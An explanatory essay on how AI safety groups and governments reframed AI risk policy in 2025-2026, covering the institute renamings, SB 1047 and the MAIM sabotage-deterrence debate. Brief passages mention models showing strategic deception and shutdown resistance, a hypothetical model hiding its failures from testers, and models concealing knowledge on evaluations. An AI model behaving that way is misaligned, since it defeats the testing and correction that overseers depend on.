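# How AI safety organizations changed their messaging in 2025 and 2026

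## What AI safety groups argued before 2025, and why it stopped working

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, lobbying groups and research bodies that work mainly to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. They are separate from the companies that build the technology and the government institutes that test it. In 2023 and 2024 most of them argued, in some form, that coming frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time) could do enormous damage, perhaps kill everyone, so governments should supervise or stop their development. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, was unreceptive to that argument and openly disliked the word "safety". Over the next two years, some organizations turned to national security, competition with China or harm to children. Some stopped talking about extinction, while others discussed it more plainly than before.

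Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm short of that, such as mass deaths from a weapon that an AI system helped someone make. Either could in principle result from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop, or from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. But the usual argument that AI could cause extinction depends on loss of control. A group that stops talking about loss of control and starts talking about terrorists using chatbots has therefore normally dropped extinction too, even if it doesn't say so.

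A group reframes a policy when it gives a new reason for the same policy, and changes its demands when it asks for a different one. Suppose a group wants the government to test every frontier model before release. If it defended the tests in 2023 as protection against extinction and defends the same tests in 2025 as protection against Chinese spies, it has reframed them. If it now asks only that companies publish the results of their own tests, it has changed its demands, even if its reasons are the same. The two are harder to separate in practice because a new reason can undermine an old demand. For example, a group that bases its argument on the race with China can't easily ask the US to stop competing.

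### The organizations and their demands

The public campaigns wanted development to stop, at least for a while. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, went first in March 2023 with an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A year later the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024), but no leading company paused. PauseAI (2024), an activist group, wanted no training beyond GPT-4's level until developers knew how to do it safely and under democratic control. It thought that the United States, or even California alone, could go first, but it wanted a global pause because it did not expect anyone to hold back for long while competitors carried on. In May 2024 it protested in 14 cities, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI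 models* (2024), hoping to reach the ministers who would attend that month's AI summit in Seoul. In October 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, published a full program, *A Narrow Path*, which took extinction risk as given and proposed policies to hold it off for at least 20 years.

Much of the intellectual case came from two organizations that did both research and advocacy. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, also had a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had spent most of its 24 years on the technical problem of building AI far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe, but had concluded that this research was going much too slowly. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime,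 it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch," meaning international controls on computing power and accompanying procedures that would let them halt development later. By the end of the year, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

In Washington, the requests looked more like ordinary legislation, though some were large. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) was a complete draft law for Congress, with permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring, emergency powers and changes to civil liability. A new federal agency would run the system, according to the center's press release. The center also proposed much smaller measures to Congress in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024): cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. Americans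 for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit led by Brad Carson, defended the federal government's technical expertise in AI. In 2024 Encode, a youth-led group then called Encode Justice, supported a bill in California.

The groups' demands ranged from a worldwide shutdown to whistleblower protection, a wider range than their shared vocabulary suggests. Not everyone had been speaking freely before Trump returned to office, either. MIRI complained in May 2024 that many people at other organizations agreed with it in private but gave the public a "watered-down version of the message", though it named nobody and was arguing for its own blunt approach.

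### One sentence, and the method behind it

The high point of the earlier period was a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not sign.

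A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to help them do so. In its own announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center said it hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people in politics treat as respectable. The one-sentence statement contained no policy, which is probably why the heads of three competing companies could sign it. It therefore did not help settle later arguments about what to do.

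The statement did give the groups authority, which their work in Washington depended on because most politicians knew little about AI. The Center for AI Policy described its work as helping Congress and federal agencies "understand advanced AI development". MIRI wrote more frankly that some policymakers lacked the background to verify its claims or even to reason deeply about them, so it wanted to reach the advisers they trusted, especially those with experience in national security. Legislators who couldn't judge the argument had to judge the people making it, who in 2023 included Nobel-caliber scientists and the executives whom regulation would bind.

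The method worked for a time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes 2023 as a year when safety was "top of mind" for many policymakers and developers, and when OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. The United States and Britain each set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate new models.

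The safety groups' borrowed authority counted for less once legislators were also hearing from others who had authority of their own. By the spring of 2024, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were telling the same legislators that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had called for regulation of frontier models the year before, now wanted advocates to tell him what specific harm a law would prevent. That was a fair question, but hard to answer for groups whose central claim was about systems that did not yet exist. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, opposed licenses for frontier models and thought his colleagues were coming to agree with him.

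### California's SB 1047

The groups' most serious attempt at an answer was a state bill by Senator Scott Wiener, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have to write and follow a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules.

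The bill's definition of critical harm covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in ways that would be criminal if a person did them. The weapons clause addresses misuse, and the clause on unsupervised criminal conduct is as close as a statute could easily come to addressing loss of control. These are all catastrophic risks, and neither the bill's findings nor its definitions mention extinction. In its main legislative project, the movement had thus already recast its founding worry as something smaller and easier to prove, a year before anyone in Washington required it to.

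Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted that Hinton and Bengio backed the bill. Both houses passed it in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security" while burdening even the most basic uses of large models. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

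The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action led the campaign. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation. The groups still dispute what the defeat taught them about how to argue. Newsom's message does show that eminent supporters were not enough to satisfy him, because he asked for evidence. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute as an example of the evidence-based work he preferred. Five months later, the institute was fighting to keep its staff.

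### Washington changes hands

By then Republicans had begun to treat AI safety as a Democratic cause. Biden's executive order covered civil rights and bias as well as dangerous models, and its critics attacked all of it. The platform that Republican delegates adopted on July 15, 2024 (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*) promised to repeal the order on the ground that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes a belief among some Republicans that people who talk about "AI safety" are often promoting progressive social policy under another name. He grants that the belief has some basis, because the phrase does sometimes cover misinformation and diversity. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden had "derailed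 the bipartisan momentum" toward a law by acting alone through an executive order.

The safety groups did not see themselves as partisan, and they had polling on their side. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told TIME that AI safety was a bipartisan issue. The same article cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, in which 75 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats preferred a careful, controlled approach over racing ahead. Such a poll shows which approach people favor, but not how much the issue matters to them compared with prices or immigration. A party can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues.

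Donald Trump won the election in November 2024 and revoked Biden's order soon after taking office. On January 23, 2025, he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy.

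On February 11 Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris, the successor to Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023. He told the delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued partly from growth and partly from fairness, saying that restrictions would protect the companies already in the lead. Axios highlighted the line people remembered, that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), Vance also denied that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but few people repeated that softer sentence. More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI, but the United States did not, Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*.

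Trump and Vance were only part of the cause. Kraus points out that France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before the American election, when it had a promising company of its own, Mistral, to protect. Industry lobbying and the technology's commercial success pushed other governments the same way. If Trump had lost, the American groups would not have faced a hostile White House, but governments would still have been less receptive to safety arguments than they were in 2023.

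A week after the Paris summit, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the AI Safety Institute. The firings would target probationary employees, who made up most of the institute's staff because it was barely a year old. Axios could not tell whether the administration objected to the institute's work or was simply firing the people who were easiest to dismiss.

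*AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) collected the groups' first responses. Ten months earlier, the Center for AI Policy had introduced its model law with a warning about "undermining humanity's future". Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, now said that cutting the agency would save the government very little at an "immense" cost to national security, and that the country would lose its means of monitoring nuclear and biological risks. He still used the word "catastrophe". Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Meyer that cutting the agency was "a gift to China" and did not mention catastrophe. Both men wanted the government to keep its AI experts, as they would have under Biden, but they gave reasons that a Republican commerce secretary might accept.

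## February to June 2025: from "safety" to "security"

Britain announced that it was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute before the threatened firings in Washington made the news. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Britain had also declined to sign the Paris declaration, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, so the new name could easily look like a second gesture toward the Trump administration.

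The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse. The team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, but would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programs in his department were dealing with bias.

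The institute was still concerned about loss of control, although every example of a risk in the announcement involved people misusing AI: weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists also wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". Near the start of that speech he had rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but his warning used a good part of their argument. He repeated it in his letter to the committee, where he wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves".

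### The American changes

The US government first changed its messaging to outside scientists. The AI Safety Institute had a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organizations that helped it develop standards. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency, first recruited members in 2023, it asked for expertise in fields including "responsible AI" and for help making AI safe and trustworthy. In early March 2025, NIST sent members a revised research agreement, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

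*AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged members to look for discrimination in models' outputs. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the new agreement and confirmed the deletions in a story that Broadband Breakfast ran as *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias*.

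Some accounts overstated this change. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, but the other reports fit better with Smith's narrower version, in which only a list of skills changed. Nobody forbade the members to study dangerous models. The new priority was about bias, and two of the three deleted terms were at least partly about bias too. "AI safety" was probably removed with them because the administration regarded all three as names for the same progressive project.

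The institute's own name then lost the word "safety". On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a name keeping the word was under consideration, citing a source who had seen an early draft of the press release. The draft gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. At an awards event the same day, he called the center a place where people would go "voluntarily", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces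 New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

CAISI kept the institute's central job of making voluntary agreements with AI companies and evaluating their models for dangerous abilities. FedScoop judged its primary role "more or less the same". CAISI's new international tasks were to compare American systems with those of adversaries, search foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker), and defend American companies against "burdensome" regulation by other governments.

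The institute also lost its original purpose. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* compared the old institute's mission, to "advance the science of AI safety", with the new one's, to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) argued that the government was choosing speed over scrutiny. It also noted that OpenAI had suggested in March that the government turn the institute into a single "front door" for AI companies. Lutnick's department now described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

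The department also shortened the list of risks. It asked CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and did not mention loss of control. The closest item was "covert, malicious behavior", which CAISI was to look for only in adversaries' systems. Both governments had now dropped work on bias, but only the British one still talked about AI escaping human control.

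### What counts as security

The Center for AI Policy, which had drafted the model law with permits for advanced AI, responded the day Kyle announced the British change. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) defines safety as preventing harm in general, including harm from faulty equipment, and security as usually meaning protection from someone hostile. Nuclear safety, for example, deals with reactor failures, while airport security deals with passengers who might be dangerous. The center noted that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both.

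The center did not mind if American policymakers copied the British name ("That's fine") and thought nobody should waste time on nomenclature. But it wanted the American institute to keep studying technical faults in AI systems as well as misuse. Studying misuse alone, it argued, was like ignoring the safety of an airplane and worrying only about who the pilot was. It was concerned that systems might malfunction while running water supplies, electricity grids or financial markets, and it noted that AI models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to shutdown. The essay was wrong about Britain, since it took the British institute's new scope to cover only harms with a clear perpetrator, and Kyle's speech that day described a broader scope. Its warning about the United States was more accurate, as CAISI's list of risks four months later had roughly the gap the center had feared.

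Two hypothetical cases illustrate the gap. In the first, a terrorist asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily. In the second, engineers test a model that will help run a power grid. The model hides its failures from them, so it passes and they install it.

The first case is a security problem by almost any definition. The developer can train the model to refuse, check who is using it, and measure how much its answers would help a novice. The second case has no attacker. Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests would not help, because nobody asked it for anything harmful. The engineers need a way to find out whether it behaves differently when they aren't testing it, and a definition of security that requires an attacker does not cover that problem.

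An institute that ignores concealment can also misjudge the risk of misuse, because a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens is reliable only if the model does not conceal that knowledge.

Under CAISI's 2025 remit, whether the center could investigate a model for concealing its failures might depend on where the model came from. It could investigate a Chinese model's concealment as covert behavior that a foreign developer might have planted. No item on the remit's list would clearly cover the same behavior in an American model, although the words "such as" gave the staff some discretion.

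Specialists in computer security often mean something even narrower by "security". The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security covers protecting models from hacking, data theft and tampering. That definition excludes even the terrorist, because he has only asked the model a question, not attacked it.

### Who took up the word

The safety groups that responded to the renamings mostly accepted the loss of the word "safety". *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the group's Brad Carson welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" when Lutnick announced CAISI in June. Carson praised the center's attention to security vulnerabilities and asked Congress to give it enough money and authority. He still wanted the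 government to keep its AI experts, as he had in February, so this was reframing in the strict sense of changing the wording but keeping the demand.

The same month, a new nonprofit with "secure" in its name, the Alliance for Secure AI, began work. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, who worked with conservatives in particular, complained in International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative* that very few people were asking "what we might be giving up" for AI. That worry has little to do with hackers or terrorists, and "secure" in the Alliance's name meant much the same as "safe" in the names of older groups.

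Other organizations used the word "security" for different ends. The Center for Frontier AI Security (2025), which announced its launch in October 2025, wanted to put AI to use in defense and intelligence. Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business attended its first meeting. In July 2026 a group of companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, it held that defenders need open models, which they can inspect and run on their own machines. Some safety advocates wanted limits on such models, so a legislator could not tell from the phrase "secure AI" whether a group wanted fewer open models or more.

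Most of the public objections to the renamings came from people whose main subject was fairness or corporate accountability. Smith defended research on bias as science. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, attacked the British institute's new partnership with the defense laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that frontier models have weaknesses that make them a security threat themselves when governments use them for defense. These critics had more to lose than the safety groups did. Preventing bias had never been central to the Center for AI Policy's case, and the group briefly conceded that the merit of doing so "can be debated."

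### Leicht's argument against a new label

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought such concessions would not be nearly enough. *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, which he wrote after the Paris summit, first explains why the earlier method had worked. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and were glad to have experts explain it, and the experts included warnings in their explanations. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly, then founded the institute and hosted the first AI Safety Summit.

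Leicht argued that this opening had closed by 2025. Politicians had learned something about AI and overestimated how much, so they no longer wanted experts to teach them. They had also learned where the experts stood, since anyone could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. If an expert made a clever new argument for a familiar proposal, politicians would suspect that it was what the other party had wanted last year.

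Leicht thought a new name could signal a new agenda, but the agenda had to change first. He illustrated this with the apostle who changed his name. In his example, Saulus, head of AI safety, has spent years in Congress calling for limits on open models and warning about loss of control. He comes back as Paulus, head of AI security, and calls for the same things. When someone asks him how security differs from safety, he can't very well reply that "security sounds great to Republicans".

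The rest of the argument was about what makes politicians act. They may act because voters care about an issue, but few voters put AI safety near the top of their concerns. They may also act because their party has adopted the issue. The Democrats hadn't adopted AI safety, and had barely protested at Vance's speech, yet Republicans still associated the issue with them. Finally, both parties may quietly pass a measure if neither has much to lose by it. But the safety groups' demands might slow economic growth or let China gain ground, and a Republican who backed them would seem to be helping Biden's side.

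Leicht concluded that bipartisan support "has to be bought". In his view, adding secure data centers and strict export controls to their program had not helped the groups, because they had not dropped anything from it. He asked whether they could credibly talk about security while still objecting to an arms race. He also suggested that they keep their distance from state bills like SB 1047, which he thought would win them little and confirm their reputation for favoring regulation.

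He was persuasive about the obstacles but much vaguer about concessions. He asked which of their 2023 proposals the groups were willing to give up and left the answer for later. The answer matters because some concessions would defeat the groups' purpose. For example, a group that stopped warning about loss of control might gain Republican allies but have very few of its own policies left for them to support.

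Some conservatives saw through the new label, as Leicht had predicted. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, complained that the administration had "simply rebranded" the AI Safety Institute when it could have dismantled it. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, was more hopeful about framing. It advised European officials to approach Washington about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, without presenting any of this as an AI safety initiative. That sounds like the relabeling Leicht warned against, but the Fund was also advising Europeans to raise only the subjects on which Americans already agreed with them.

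### What the renamed institutes did next

Leicht's argument is about persuasion, but a name can be useful without persuading anybody. It may let a minister announce that he has changed an office he doesn't want to close. The staff then keep their jobs and much of their work, and are still there when the politics shift. On this view, the complaint from MRC Free Speech America is evidence that the tactic succeeded.

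In Britain much of the work did continue, including research that an attacker-based definition of security would exclude. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control and faithful to what people intend. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned in Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". The fund started with about £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. When the institute named the first 60 grant recipients, it put the total at £27 million. This is strong evidence that safety research survived the removal of "safety" from the institute's name. But the British government had never threatened to close the institute, so we can't tell from this example whether a new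 name saves an office that is in danger.

The American institute was in danger but survived, and it is doubtful how much the new name had to do with that. Before Trump took office, groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies were already pressing Congress to make the institute permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing, Fortune noted. And if the draft that Axios described was genuine, officials had planned to keep most of the institute's duties while "Safety" was still in its name. The companies' support probably mattered more than the new name, though the name made the decision to keep the institute easier to defend.

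The work that survived included a project with Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. The institute agreed to develop tests with Scale in February 2025, while it was expecting mass firings, and the government chose to start with chemistry. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the resulting test, which has 600 questions on chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. Scale gave the test to about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about two-thirds of the time. Even when the models recognized that a question might have a harmful use, they usually answered it. The test is valuable for studying how models could help terrorists, but it does not address models that hide their failures. A model that deliberately answered badly would look less dangerous than it was.

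NIST also kept its consortium, which it renamed the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. It shifted the consortium's focus toward innovation and adoption and restarted its group on chemical and biological security. It is hard to tell how much the consortium had done in between because NIST had published no record of its meetings or accomplishments, as FedScoop noted in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

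CAISI also gained political standing. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor was Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had opposed licenses for frontier models two years earlier. He was evidently willing to protect a center that tested models by agreement with developers, but not to require developers to get licenses. This fits Leicht's point about cost better than any explanation based on the center's name.

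The center was still weak. An Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), found in November 2026 that the center received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had stopped publishing its research. The government had fired one director within days of hiring them in April. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Officials at the center had since been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared this would let politics shape the center's findings, while others hoped it would bring more money and attention.

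CAISI was renamed again after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Safety groups had used the term for a future AI far beyond human ability, which they thought might kill everyone. Trump used it for AI in general and called it "a much more accurate term", though he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

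## March to July 2025: the national security case

While the two governments were taking "safety" out of their institutes' names, some safety groups began to argue that safeguards on AI would make America more powerful. Varun Krovi, then executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, made an early version of this argument in February 2025. His group had helped lead the campaign for SB 1047 the year before. In Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, he recommended export controls on AI chips and federal support for making chips in the US. He called both "concrete steps the US can take to ensure AI safety and security" and said they fit the administration's commitment to innovation. In the same article, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute spoke of preventing catastrophic risks and of a "strategic advantage over China".

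Export controls have a plausible connection to safety. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them, so a government that decides who gets the chips has some say over who can build the most dangerous systems. A small number of builders is also easier to supervise. Domestic chip production has a much weaker connection to safety. A model is equally dangerous whether its chips were made in Arizona or Taiwan, and new factories add to the world's supply. The factories would protect the United States if it lost access to Taiwan's chips, which is a good reason to build them but has little to do with making AI safe.

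### *Superintelligence Strategy*

A month later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) gave the argument a theoretical basis in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They asked how governments could get through the arrival of superintelligence, as the safety groups used the word, without a war or a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt had run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI. Krovi described their plan as "a call to action" in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* and urged policymakers to carry it out.

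Hendrycks and his co-authors repeated the movement's original warning that developers might lose control of a superintelligence, which could end in human extinction. But they presented it alongside two dangers that defense officials already understood: that a rival state might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, and that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons or attack infrastructure.

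Two of the three parts of their plan were nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation meant keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect their models from theft, and the models would refuse to help with weapons. Competitiveness meant keeping the United States strong, for example by making more chips at home and writing laws for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

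The original part was a form of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would strike back. If the United States handed its AI research over to thousands of AI systems that designed their own successors with little human supervision, Chinese leaders might fear that the project would succeed and give America weapons they could not match. They might also fear that it would go wrong and produce an AI that nobody could control. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished.

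They could begin by secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centers, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. American leaders, expecting this, would avoid the most dangerous research or let inspectors in to show that they weren't doing it. Chinese leaders would hold back for the same reason.

For deterrence to work, each side has to see what the other is doing in time to stop it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, defended that assumption in September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that the biggest data centers are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state's spies to get in. They also expected automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence,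 which would leave rivals time to act.

MAIM relies less on retaliation than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first to disable a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore thought MAIM could work even if the victim never learned who sabotaged its project. But the saboteur still has to make the big assumption that a country that has just lost some of its most valuable data centers won't respond by going to war.

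The plan's nonproliferation and deterrence goals also conflict. Nonproliferation requires companies to guard their models closely, but deterrence works only if foreign governments can still get in to spy and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja asked states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Companies would thus need security that stops terrorists but not Chinese intelligence. That may be possible, since states have far more resources than terrorists do, but it would be hard to explain to senators.

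### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Some of the most detailed criticism came from inside the safety movement. MIRI's essay *Refining MAIM* (April 2025) accepts that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence. Its main objection is that states would not know when to act. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as a line nobody should cross, but by then it might be almost too late to respond. Companies would also approach the line gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less than they do.

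Inspections would help states detect the activity they want to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues expected states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but MIRI's essay calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity that it can't detect without them.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence does not require an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This reply answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about detection. A power grid failure is obvious, but a foreign government might well not notice when a company's AI systems start running the company's research.

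The critics also doubted that sabotage would stop anyone. According to MIRI's essay, engineers who find a corrupted training run can restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace.

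In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr went further. Mazarr, who studies deterrence at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. His colleague Iskander Rehman and others at RAND had argued, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed, so it might as well try to continue.

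Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM would be useful even against a state that went ahead regardless, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, leaving less for research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is reasonable, but it is a much smaller claim than saying MAIM would deter every state from trying.

The most serious objection was that MAIM could start the war it was meant to prevent. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia and might easily misread what it saw. Mazarr added that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could get away with striking first. Under MAIM, he argued, both sides would constantly be preparing to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI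 projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja thought these critics were blaming MAIM for dangers that superintelligence would create anyway. In their view, governments would be tempted to attack a rival's project with or without a doctrine, and agreed warnings and a gradual scale of responses would at least make a sudden attack less likely.

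Much of this disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja feared that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted this because the United States and China were probably only months apart. Mazarr expected superintelligence to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is right, no single moment would justify a strike, and MAIM is dangerous and mostly unnecessary. But states will be tempted to strike if Hendrycks is right, and even a shaky plan for managing that temptation could be worth having.

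Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, later tried to put a number on the theory. Delaney broke it into three claims, with China as the saboteur:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70 percent likely).
- If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60 percent).

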